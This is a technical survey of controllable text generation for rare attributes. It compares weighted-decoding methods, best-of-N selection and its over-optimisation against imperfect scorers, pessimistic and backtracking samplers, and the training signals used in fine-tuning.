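V is hard to compute. Summing over all continuations is infeasible, and estimating V by sampling is again limited by the low base rate. In the 20-step example, V after a right first token is 1/2¹⁹, so comparing first tokens by sampling would take about half a million continuations to see one success. *TRACE Back from the Future* objects to methods that sample future text for the same reason, since their estimates vary widely when the attribute is rare. Small errors in V can also build up over a long text.

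### How four methods obtain the weight

Four well-known methods replace V with something a program can compute at each step.

| Method | Weight on a candidate token | Extra work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A classifier's probability that the finished text will have the attribute | The classifier rates the 200 likeliest tokens |
| GeDi | The probability of the desired class, raised to the control strength | Two passes of a class-conditional language model |
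| DExperts | The ratio of two tuned models' probabilities, raised to the control strength | One pass of each tuned model |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | e to the power of control strength times predicted reward | A reward model rates the k likeliest tokens |

FUDGE follows the Bayes derivation most closely. The team gave many prefixes of each training text the label of the complete text, so the classifier learned to predict how a text would turn out. Many earlier methods rated only the words written so far. The team left out a control-strength parameter because it would depart from Bayes' rule. *FUDGE* acknowledges that the method can't fully guarantee the attribute, since the classifier is approximate and the method discards tokens outside the top 200.

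In one FUDGE test, GPT2-Medium was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. The base model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, which mainly shows how narrow the rule-based checker was.

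The team trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings on 10 million samples of the base model's writing, which contained practically no correct couplets, and added their log probabilities. Each property is presumably common enough on its own to learn, even though the combination is not. This works only if the attribute splits into roughly independent parts.

Rating candidate tokens one by one is slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a small language model as the classifier, fine-tuned to write text of the desired class or its opposite depending on a code at the start. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities that the model gives a partial text under the two codes into a probability for the desired class. The model rates every possible next token in one pass, so two passes, one with each code, cover the whole vocabulary. An ordinary classifier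 would need a separate pass for each of 20,000 or more tokens.

Krause and colleagues tested the method on 50 book openings, using a guide model trained on film reviews. Annotators rated the tone from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Unguided GPT2-XL text averaged 3.18, and text guided towards negativity averaged 1.98. Ratings of how much the text resembled a book fell only slightly, from 4.18 to 4.02 on a similar scale. When the guide model wrote the text itself, annotators took most of it for film reviews.

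If the two tuned models behind DExperts were perfect, then by Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities for a token would equal the factor by which that token changes the odds of the attribute. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so for a rare attribute the two are almost the same, and a control strength of 1 would be close to the correct weight. Liu, Sap and colleagues used 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. Adding and subtracting logits in the same way can also substitute for tuning a large model.

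The DExperts sentiment results are the best evidence here that reweighting tokens can produce outputs that ordinary sampling misses. On prompts for which GPT-2 Large had produced no positive continuations, DExperts made 36% of the continuations positive. On neutral prompts, it raised the positive share from 50% to 94%. Steering toward negative sentiment made 64% of continuations negative on prompts where the base model had been positive 99% of the time. Each tuned model had learned from only about 4,000 film reviews. But on the prompts where the base model had produced no positive continuations, nearly two thirds of the steered continuations still weren't positive.

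Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, train a small reward model to predict a score between 0 and 1 for the finished text. The model processes text from left to right and caches its earlier computations, so it only has to process the new token for each candidate.

Its weight departs from Bayes' rule in a way that matters for rare attributes. The reward model predicts the average final score and the program exponentiates that average, but the tilted distribution requires the average of the exponentiated scores. Suppose the attribute is yes-or-no, the control strength is 10, and the chance of the attribute is 1% after one token and zero after another. The first token should gain a factor of 0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, over the second. Exponentiating the average gives it a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1.

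Guidance adds little computation when the base model is much larger than the guide. Deng and Raffel estimate that with GPT-2 Large as the base model, GeDi multiplies the computation needed for generation by 1.9, DExperts by 3.0 and their own method by 3.4. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a small guide, each adds 1% to 3%.

### Exact lookahead in a simpler model

In all four methods, a trained model has to predict how an unfinished text will turn out. TRACE replaces much of that prediction with an exact calculation on a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the base model. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed set of hidden states, each of which produces tokens with fixed probabilities. Because the next state depends only on the current one, it is feasible to sum over all possible continuations.

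The classifier has to be simple too. It gives each token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. Write E(z, t) for the expected product of all the weights after position t, if the hidden state at that position is z. Then

E(z, t) = Σ P(z′ | z) · [ Σ P(v | z′) · w(v) ] · E(z′, t+1)

The outer sum runs over next states z′ and the inner sum over tokens v. The program computes E in a single backward pass from the end of the text, where E is 1. During generation, it only updates the probabilities of the hidden states and looks up the stored values.

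The result is exact for the hidden Markov model and approximate for the base model. Guided generation takes about 1.1 times as long as unguided generation. The team trained the hidden Markov model once, and each new attribute then took at most about ten seconds to train. For 76 characters to imitate, each with about 300 question-and-answer pairs, training took about three seconds per character.

A product of word weights ignores word order, so it gives "dull, not lovely" and "lovely, not dull" the same score. The team found that it predicted toxicity less well than neural classifiers did, but guidance still reduced toxicity. For GPT-2 Large, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations fell from an average of 0.385 to 0.187 with guidance, and for the newer Gemma-2B it fell from 0.359 to 0.189.

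The comparison with older methods is less reliable. TRACE compares its score of 0.187 with 0.314 for DExperts, but the DExperts score comes from a test in which unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.527. Deng and Raffel recomputed every method's scores for their own comparison because the scoring service, Perspective API, changes over time.

Toxicity tests also provide little evidence about rare attributes. In the TRACE test, unmodified GPT-2 produced toxic text within 25 attempts for only about a quarter of the prompts, so most samples already had the desired attribute, non-toxicity.

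### How large the weight has to be

Suppose that, partway through a cheerful reply, the word that would turn it negative has a base probability of 0.0001. Raising that probability to 0.5 requires weighting the word 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999, times as heavily as the other words.

An exact value function could produce a factor this large. If the chance of a negative reply were 0.99 after this word and 0.0001 after any other, the factor would be 9,900. A typical classifier's estimates differ much less between words. If they are 0.99 after this word and 0.30 after the others, the factor is 3.3, and the word's probability rises from 0.01% to only 0.033%.

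The usual remedy is a higher control strength. Raising 3.3 to the power c gives 9,999 when

c = log 9,999 / log 3.3 ≈ 7.7

But the exponent applies to every word at every step. If the classifier rates two ordinary words at 0.33 and 0.30, the difference may be noise. Without an exponent, it changes their relative odds by a factor of 1.1. An exponent of 7.7 raises that factor to 2.1, and an exponent of 30, which Krause and colleagues used in nearly all their experiments, raises it to 17.

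In Reward-Augmented Decoding, scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weight of one token relative to another can't exceed e raised to the control strength. A factor of 9,999 therefore needs a strength of at least 9.2, even if the reward model gives the rare word a score of 1 and every other word 0. Both calculations assume that the word is still a candidate. A word with a probability of 0.0001 may well rank below 200th, in which case FUDGE excludes it.

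### Classifiers trained on balanced labels

One reason a classifier might give 0.30 where the true chance is far lower is that it was trained on equal numbers of texts with and without the attribute. Developers often do this when an attribute is rare, because a representative sample would contain few examples of it.

Bayes' rule shows the effect. The odds of the attribute after reading a partial text equal the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier that partial text is among texts with the attribute than among texts without it. In balanced training data the odds beforehand are 1. Under the base model they are p/(1 − p). If each kind of text otherwise resembles what the base model writes, then

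true odds = classifier's odds × p/(1 − p)

At a base rate of 0.001, a rating of 0.30 corresponds to a true chance of about 0.043%, and a rating of 0.99 to about 9.0%. The classifier overstates the first by a factor of 700 and the second by a factor of 11, so the contrast between the words shrinks from the correct factor of about 210 to 3.3.

The corrected factor would raise the word with a base probability of 0.0001 to only about 2%. If the ratings are otherwise accurate, 2% is the correct probability under Bayes' rule. Other words are so much more common that most negative replies from this point would use one of them next, even though each one seldom leads to a negative reply. Raising the word to 50% would make it far more common among negative replies than it is among those the base model produces on its own.

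Krause and colleagues met a version of this problem with toxicity, where the wanted attribute, non-toxic text, is common. They trained their guide on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and some of the guided texts stopped mid-sentence. They suspected that the guide could not confidently rate a text as non-toxic until the text had ended, which favoured ending it early. They fixed this by manually adding a bias equivalent to a prior probability of 88% for non-toxic text.

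Developers can apply the odds correction if they know the base rate, or train on unbalanced samples from the base model. Those samples preserve the true proportions but contain few positive examples. The FUDGE team used them for metre, although they thought balancing the labels would probably improve performance. In DExperts, the relative sizes of the two training sets cancel out of the ratio, at least in the ideal case.

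### What a high control strength does to the text

Researchers noticed early on that weighted decoding could produce poor text. *FUDGE* cites a 2019 study by See and colleagues as evidence that earlier versions performed badly. Deng and Raffel cite the same study for the observation that weighted decoding often does worse than methods that involve further training.

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute the problem to where the control acts. They argue that a stronger setting makes incoherent and repetitive text more likely because it pushes the attribute into positions where it does not belong. For instance, "I'm going to get a couple" needs "of" next, and a strongly negative word there would spoil the sentence. Their method, CAT-PAW, adds a small regulator that adjusts the control signal at each position.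 They report that it helped four existing methods on sentiment, topic and toxicity.

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a more abrupt failure they call attribute collapse, in which fluency falls rapidly and the text becomes unusable once the control strength passes a critical value. They measure fluency mainly by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that another language model gives to the tokens, so less predictable text has higher perplexity.

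In the sentiment test, each method steered GPT-2 Medium to generate 50 positive and 50 negative texts from each of 15 prompts. A separate classifier classified their sentiment, and annotators rated the fluency of 100 of the texts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Texts with the target sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
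| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

GeDi's low fluency may be partly due to the test settings. Zhong and colleagues sampled from the 200 most likely tokens, whereas Krause and colleagues always took the single most likely token and penalised repetition. Under the latter settings, annotators rated GeDi's non-toxic text slightly better than unguided text (3.44 versus 3.23 out of 4).

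Zhong and colleagues explain the collapse with the prompt "The painting". Suppose a model tuned on positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.1 as the next word and "of" a probability of 0.03, while one tuned on negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The positive-class probabilities are then 0.91 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", so a high exponent favours "The painting good". Their remedy replaces each probability P with −1/ln P before the comparison, which compresses the differences and changes the class probabilities to 0.67 and 0.46.

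The illustration is weaker evidence than the measurements, because Air-Decoding used an exponent of 140 in this test. At that strength, even the compressed values would favour "good" by a factor of more than 10²². Control strengths also can't be compared between methods, since the same exponent can act on very different weights.

Part of any rise in perplexity comes from the attribute itself, because text that the base model rarely writes is improbable by definition. In the couplet test, perplexity was 44 for the base model's lines, 71 for FUDGE's and 334 for Shakespeare's. Low perplexity can also be misleading, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

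Newer methods have the same trade-off. In *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, a 2026 follow-up to TRACE, Liu, Zhao and colleagues raised the original model's guidance strength from 1 to 5. Toxicity fell, but perplexity rose from 36.7 to 206.6. In one example, the base model favoured the word "arena". The hidden Markov model overestimated the probability that "of bloodshed" would follow, so the guidance suppressed "arena" and chose a comma instead.

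They also found that the hidden Markov model contained trap states, which it almost never leaves. One such state produces only the end-of-text token, and its expected non-toxicity is 1.0, compared with an average of 0.07 over all states. Strong guidance therefore favours ending the text, much as it did with GeDi. About 6.5% of the outputs had three words or fewer.

To fix this, they train the hidden Markov model to match the base model's probabilities more closely, whereas the original training only made sample texts likely. With two versions of this training, perplexity was about 27 at a strength of 3, and fewer than 0.5% of outputs were that short. They again tested toxicity with GPT-2 Large, so the results don't show how well the fix works for attributes that the base model rarely produces.

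Chittepu and colleagues describe token-level guidance by a reward model as a heuristic, because it does not compute the true probability of the next token given the final reward. In their 2026 tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-N outperformed the other methods that leave the base model unchanged and came close to fine-tuning. Best-of-N has an advantage in such tests because its scorer rates complete replies and the base model can often produce a good one.

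## When the scorer is wrong about rare outputs

In best-of-N, the scorer rates only complete texts. This is easier than rating unfinished ones, but the scorer can still be wrong. It is usually a trained model unless a program can check the attribute exactly, and its mistakes can be most harmful when the attribute is rare.

### Why the worst errors can stay hidden

Developers often train a scorer on base-model outputs that people have labelled. If they label 10,000 outputs, a kind of text that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts will appear once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. The scorer's ratings of such texts are then extrapolated from other texts.

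An accuracy test on fresh samples has the same gap. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a scorer's error by

ε² = Σ a(y) · (r̂(y) − r(y))²

where r(y) is the true reward of text y, r̂(y) is the scorer's rating and a(y) is the base model's probability. This is the mean squared error on samples from the base model, so each mistake counts in proportion to how often the base model writes the text. If the scorer gives the top rating of 1 to a group of worthless texts with a total probability of 0.0001, the mistake adds only 0.0001 to ε².

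Steering changes these proportions. Happy endings have a base rate of 0.005, so giving every story a happy ending makes such stories 200 times as likely. The scorer's errors on them then count 200 times as much as they did in the test. Selection also favours texts that the scorer overrates. About 63% of the time, 10,000 candidates would include at least one of the worthless texts, and best-of-N would then return one unless another candidate tied with it.

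### The coverage coefficient and a limit on every method

To measure coverage, Huang and colleagues mainly use the average ratio of target probability to base probability instead of the largest one. If t is the target distribution, the coverage coefficient is

C = Σ t(y) · t(y)/a(y)

For the conditioned distribution g, the ratio is 1/p for every text with the attribute, so C is also 1/p, which is 200 for happy endings.

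By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on texts from the target distribution is at most √C · ε. With ε = 0.05 and C = 200, the bound is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scorer could reach this bound by rating every other story perfectly and being off by 0.71 on every happy ending, because 0.005 × 0.71² is about 0.05². It would look accurate when tested on base-model samples but be nearly useless for finding happy endings.

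Huang and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid this problem. The regret of a method is the average true reward under the target distribution minus the average true reward of the method's own outputs. For any coverage coefficient of at least 16 that some target distribution can reach, there are a true reward and a scorer for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

This limit applies to every method that relies on samples, their base probabilities and the scorer's ratings, however much computation it uses. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 at a base rate of 1/16 and about 0.18 at a base rate of 0.005.

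The limit is a worst case, and a particular scorer may do much better. If its typical error on happy endings is 0.05, the same as on other stories, steering loses little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a scorer's quality, so their bounds may be conservative.

### The turning point in best-of-N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret with two parts. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough compared with C, it is

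R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε

where R is the largest possible reward. The first part falls as N grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a text as good as those from the target distribution. The second part rises. Best-of-N makes no text more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the scorer's mean squared error on the returned texts can be up to N · ε², and the square root of that is √N · ε.

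For a yes-or-no attribute, the ratio of target to base probability is the same for every acceptable text, and a better bound applies. Its first part is R · e^(−N/C), which is close to the chance that none of the N candidates has the attribute.

Suppose 0.5% of the base model's stories have a happy ending, and the scorer rates these 0.9. Another 0.01% are garbled, and the scorer mistakenly rates them 1. It correctly rates all other stories 0. Best-of-N then returns a happy ending only if its N samples include at least one happy ending and no garbled story. As N grows, the chance of this first rises and then falls.

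| Candidates N | Happy ending | Garbled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| 785 | 90.6% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.0% |

Success peaks at N = 785 and then falls almost to zero. The scorer's average rating keeps rising, from 0.89 at N = 785 to 0.999 at N = 50,000, so someone who watched only this rating would think the outputs were still improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

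The flaw matters more when the attribute is rarer. If 30% of stories had happy endings and the garbled stories were as rare as before, best-of-N's success rate would peak at 99.7%, with 23 candidates. If happy endings were as rare as the garbled stories, at 0.01%, it would peak at 25%, with about 6,900 candidates. To find a rare attribute, a program has to draw so many candidates that it also draws the rare outputs the scorer gets wrong.

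The theory locates the peak fairly well here. Huang and colleagues recommend an N of about C · log(R/ε) for yes-or-no attributes, which is 880 in this example. The theory is less accurate about the size of the regret. With constant factors left out, the bound at N = 880 is 0.38, while the true regret is about 0.09.

Huang and colleagues also show that in some cases regret does grow in proportion to √N · ε, apart from logarithmic factors. With graded rewards, even the best choice of N can leave a regret of about ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for the best possible method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these values are 0.01 and 0.001. The N at which regret starts to rise may also differ between prompts, and a developer may have no way to find it for each one.

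Their experiments show the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems. They generated 20,000 answers per problem and drew lists of N answers from them, varying N. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while its ratings kept rising.

The damage was smaller or absent with stronger scorers. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 candidates per problem with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared accuracy with that of a single sample. Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% with OASST, but raised it by 4.1% with a 2-billion-parameter scorer, 12.1% with a 3-billion-parameter scorer and 13.1% with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. Over-optimisation is therefore not inevitable at list sizes people might use, although Huang and colleagues didn't separately test problems on which correct answers are rare.

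### Pessimistic sampling

In best-of-N, the number of candidates controls both how good the best one is and how far the outputs can move from the base distribution. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call inference-time pessimism. It approximates a distribution in which the base probability of each text is multiplied by

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

Here β controls how cautious the method is, and λ is a threshold chosen so that the new probabilities add up to one. The program draws N candidates and uses their ratings to estimate λ. It then goes through the candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one more sample from the base model.

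The weight rises linearly with the rating, so a slightly higher rating gives a text only a limited advantage. In the example with garbled stories, a β of 0.001 gives happy endings a weight of 194 and garbled stories a weight of 294. Since happy endings are 50 times as common, they make up 97% of the outputs. Drawing more candidates doesn't reduce this share, because the weights depend on β and not on N.

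The choice of β still matters. With β = 0.01, the method is too conservative and only 45% of the outputs have a happy ending. With β = 0.0001, the share rises to 88%, but with β = 0.00001 every output is garbled. In theory, β should be ε/√C, which is about 0.0009 here, but developers seldom know ε or C for a given prompt.

With the recommended β, the method's regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the general lower bound up to a constant factor. But if the scorer gives happy endings and ordinary stories the same rating, no β will separate them. For a given β, drawing more candidates can't push regret above the guaranteed level, although performance can still fall somewhat if it starts out better than the guarantee.

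In the Phi-3-Mini test on GSM8K, pessimism changed the 5.6% loss with OASST to a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest scorers, it did about as well as best-of-N or slightly worse. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect the differences were often small because answers were either right or wrong, which is the case where best-of-N already has a good guarantee.

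The more familiar exponential weights can require far more samples. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with exponential weights instead of always taking the top one. To speed this up, it draws candidates from a small draft model and corrects the weights. The number of samples in its guarantee grows with the coverage coefficient between the draft model and the main model, and with e^(2cR), where c is the control strength.

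This guarantee can be extremely pessimistic. The first section used a weight of 9,801 to raise an attribute's rate from 1% to 99%. With a single model, the guarantee requires about 913 million samples to come within a KL divergence of 0.1 of that tilted distribution. Geuter and colleagues also quote a bound that uses the actual variance of the weights, by which about 920 samples are enough. The guarantee requires so many more because it uses only the range of the rewards, not how often the model produces highly rated texts.

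### Small errors over a long text

Small scoring errors can also add up in weighted decoding, because it uses the scorer at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong with an approximate value function.

In the first example, a base model writes texts of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. The attribute is that the text contains no c, so under the conditioned distribution a and b are equally likely at every position. Suppose the approximate value function is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + δ whenever the latest letter is a. Sampling with this function still never produces c, so every text has the attribute, but it produces a with probability (1 + δ)/(2 + δ) at each position instead of 1/2.

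For δ = 0.1, that probability is 52.4%. A text of 100 letters has about 52 a's on average instead of 50, and the normal variation is about 5, so the bias is hard to notice. A text of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and the normal variation is about 50, so a single text usually reveals the bias. The average shift grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows with its square root. The ratio of shift to variation therefore also grows with the square root of the length, until the two distributions hardly overlap.

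In the second example, the model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the target distribution multiplies the probability of a text by e for every 1 it contains. Each digit should therefore be 1 with probability 73%. Suppose the value function is correct but one step late, so that its estimate ignores the newest digit. Both candidates for the next digit then get the same value, and guided decoding still produces ones only 50% of the time, even though the estimate is always within a factor of two of the truth. A scorer for negative replies has the same fault if it scores "How" as the start of a complaint only after "very" has followed.

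The errors in these examples are systematic, always favouring the same letter or always arriving late, whereas random errors might partly cancel out. Rohatgi and colleagues also identify a kind of approximate value function whose error doesn't grow with length. Like the exact function, it gives each partial text the average value of its possible extensions, weighted by their base probabilities, which makes it the exact value function for some other attribute or reward.

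One way to get this property is to define the value of a partial text as its probability under a tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. Guided decoding then reproduces the tuned model. A separate classifier trained to predict the final score is not necessarily consistent in this sense.

### Sampling with backtracking

In the example with the late value function, the estimates become useful only after the program has chosen the digit. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the program delete tokens. Their method, VGB, adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for counting and sampling problems.

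At each step, the program leaves the text unchanged with probability 1/2. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the estimated value of the extended text, and the weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current text. In the late example, when the program changes the text, it adds a token 59% of the time if the last digit was 1 and 35% if it was 0, so it deletes zeros more often than ones.

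The walk also prevents errors in the estimated values of partial texts from distorting the final distribution. If v extends a partial text u by one token, the weight for moving from u to v times a(u) equals the weight for moving back times a(v). Both products are a(v) · V̂(v), where V̂ is the estimated value. This product is the weight of the connection between u and v, and the long-run share of time the walk spends at a text is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished text y connects only to the text with its last token removed, so its share is proportional to a(y) · V̂(y). If the score for finished texts is exact, they therefore appear in exactly the tilted proportions, however wrong the estimates for partial texts were.

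Those estimates do affect the running time. If each is within a factor of 1 + δ of the true value, the walk gets close to the tilted distribution in about H² · (1 + δ)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating it until it stops at a finished one brings the total to about H³ steps. A modified walk would take about H² steps, which for a 500-token reply is on the order of 250,000, compared with 500 for ordinary decoding.

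Developers can rarely check that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse a weaker condition. It limits the average ratio of estimated to true values, and of true to estimated values, over texts from the target distribution. They show that a similar limit on the average over base-model samples would not be enough for any efficient method, so accuracy on those samples again does not ensure good steering.

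The guarantee under the weaker condition is also much looser. The method may give a typical target text up to 48 · H · (1 + δ)²/η times less probability than the target distribution does, where η is the share of target texts exempt from the guarantee. For H = 32 tokens, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, that factor is about 18,600. A program could recover good texts by applying best-of-N to the method's outputs, but it would need more samples.

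The most relevant experiment used a small model trained on strings of nested brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. The model completed typical strings almost perfectly but did much worse after prefixes with many round brackets, because such prefixes were rare in its training data. The value function was trained on 10,000 completions of a single prefix made up only of round brackets. With about the same number of calls to the model, none of the tested versions of two common methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the variety of correct strings.

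Another experiment used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to write test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than ordinary guided decoding, with an error of about 70 versus 92. It was not clearly better on the types of objects or the number of distinct cases. In another test, the model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and a simple rule replaced the trained value function. According to GPT-4o-mini, VGB's sentences were more coherent.

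These benefits usually required more computation. The practical version also stops at the first finished text it reaches, which can bias the outputs in a way the theory doesn't cover. Backtracking corrects only the scorer's errors about unfinished texts, so if the scorer overrates finished stories that are garbled, VGB will produce too many of them.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also limit how much influence the scorer has. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, a reward too weak to overcome the base model's bias. In its example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. With exponential weights and β = 1, using these values as rewards raises the neutral share to only 23%, while using rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

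Unlimited rewards would raise the share further, but they would also magnify the scorer's mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict rewards to the range from 0 to B and prove that the KL divergence from the base model is then at most proportional to B/β. Within that range, the best reward for the user gives B to every text whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every text below it. The threshold equals the average value that the steered model achieves with that reward.

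A two-level reward would help in the garbled-story example. If the threshold is below 0.9, happy endings and garbled stories get the same weight and keep their original ratio of 50 to 1, so only about 2% of the texts above the threshold are garbled, however large B is. But with B/β = 3, a base rate of 1% rises to only about 17%.

Wang and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one and add the method to two kinds of guided decoding. With the model Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit, unmodified output had an average reward of 2.95. Guidance by a learned value function raised it to 3.10, and adding the gradual threshold raised it to 3.37. Capping the rewards instead gave 2.96, because it erased differences between good answers. The same scorer both guided the model and provided these rewards, so the higher rewards could still reflect over-optimisation. GPT-4's ratings give some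 independent support. On average, it rated answers from the new method at least as good as those from ordinary guidance in about 67% of comparisons.

The experiments measured general helpfulness, not rare attributes. To train the value function, the team estimated each threshold from ten sampled replies per prompt. Ten replies would usually contain no example of a rare attribute, so the threshold would reflect differences among ordinary replies.

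### Learning the scorer from limited data

The results so far take the scorer's error as given. Hanneke and colleagues ask how many labelled examples a program needs to pick an acceptable reply from a list. They assume that people have labelled each reply in the training lists as acceptable or not, that the true rule for acceptability belongs to a known family, and that the base rate is above some minimum for practically every prompt. The last assumption would fail where base rates are near zero, as Brown and colleagues found on several benchmarks.

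Learning a rule for which replies are acceptable, then choosing the reply it rates best, can fail even when a simple solution exists. Suppose each prompt has a cautious reply, which is always acceptable, and a bold one, which is acceptable for some prompts in no predictable pattern. A learned rule may fit all the training data and still accept both replies to a new prompt, and the tie-break may then select an unacceptable bold reply. Choosing the cautious reply whenever it is on the list always works and requires no training.

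A pessimistic rule, which accepts a reply only if every rule consistent with the data accepts it, would also work here. But suppose the cautious and bold replies swap roles for one unknown prompt. Then neither reply is certain to be acceptable for any new prompt, so the pessimistic rule rejects both.

Hanneke and colleagues avoid both failures by learning to compare replies. The program compares every pair of replies on the list and returns the one with the most wins. If it correctly judges every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply, the winner must be acceptable. An acceptable reply beats every unacceptable one, while an unacceptable reply can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at least one fewer win.

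The paper proves that such learning is possible exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of reply pairs for which the family of rules includes every possible way of choosing one reply in each pair as the only acceptable one. The number of labelled prompts in the guarantee grows roughly with the square of the list length. For a 95% success rate, the guarantee uses lists of 13 replies at a base rate of 0.3 and 738 replies at 0.005, so it uses about 3,200 times as many labelled prompts at the lower rate.

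Training may need far fewer prompts in practice, because a program could use more than one pair of replies from each training list. The procedure takes one random pair per list, and at a base rate of 0.005 only about 1% of pairs contain exactly one acceptable reply. A list of 738 replies contains about 2,700 such pairs on average.

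## What fine-tuning changes, and where its training signal comes from

Every method described so far leaves the base model unchanged, so each new text needs the search or guidance again. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and therefore the probability that a single sample has the attribute. The developer trains the model only once, and any later sampling starts from the trained model's distribution.

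In the "amazing" test, Kim and colleagues trained Gemma-2B until 41.6% of its texts contained the word, up from 0.23%. Getting a text with the word then takes about 2.4 draws on average instead of 435. Six candidates are enough for at least a 95% chance that one contains the word, compared with 1,301 from the original model. The training used about 800,000 samples. Since the trained model saves about 430 draws per text, training reduces the total number of samples only after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for updating the weights. A developer who needs only 50 such texts would use less computation by sampling from the original model.

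### Supervised and reward signals

Supervised learning takes example texts that have the attribute and raises their log probability. Reward learning has the model generate its own texts, scores each one and raises the average reward. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies both to one image-classification task. Training follows the gradient of the correct label's probability when accuracy is the reward, and the gradient of that probability's logarithm when the usual supervised loss is used. Both objectives are best met when the correct label has probability 1, but the training steps toward that point can differ greatly in size.

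The difference is easiest to see in a model with one parameter θ, which succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Here θ is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope of each objective determines how strongly training changes θ:

- supervised learning: d(log p)/dθ = 1 − p
- expected reward: dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The second formula also holds for a softmax over many actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the slope for an action's logit as the action's probability times its reward minus the average reward, or p × (reward − average reward). If an action with probability p earns 1 and all others earn 0, the average reward is p and the slope for that action's logit is p(1 − p).

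At p = 0.5, the two slopes are 0.5 and 0.25, so the difference hardly matters. At p = 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.000999, so the supervised signal is a thousand times as strong.

The gap also affects how long training takes to get going. Suppose θ changes at a rate equal to the slope. The table gives the time until p reaches 0.5, in arbitrary units.

| Starting p | Supervised learning | Expected reward |
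|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

The supervised time grows like log(1/p) and the reward time like 1/p, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 2.3 units to the supervised time but multiplies the reward time by about ten. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) proves the same rates for larger models, provided that the length of the gradient of log p stays at or above some fixed positive value during the escape. It also covers intermediate signals, which multiply the gradient of p by 1/p^q for some q between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, a tenfold drop in the starting probability makes the escape take about three times as long.

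Like yes-or-no rewards, rewards with partial credit can give a weak training signal. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers outputs that can be a success, an error or a fallback that earns partial reward. If one of these outcomes makes up a share P of the outputs, the length of the reward gradient is at most G(1 − P), where G is a constant that depends on the model. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes when almost every output is an error or almost every output is the fallback. In the second case, training does little to move the model from fallbacks to successes.

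### What happens with real samples

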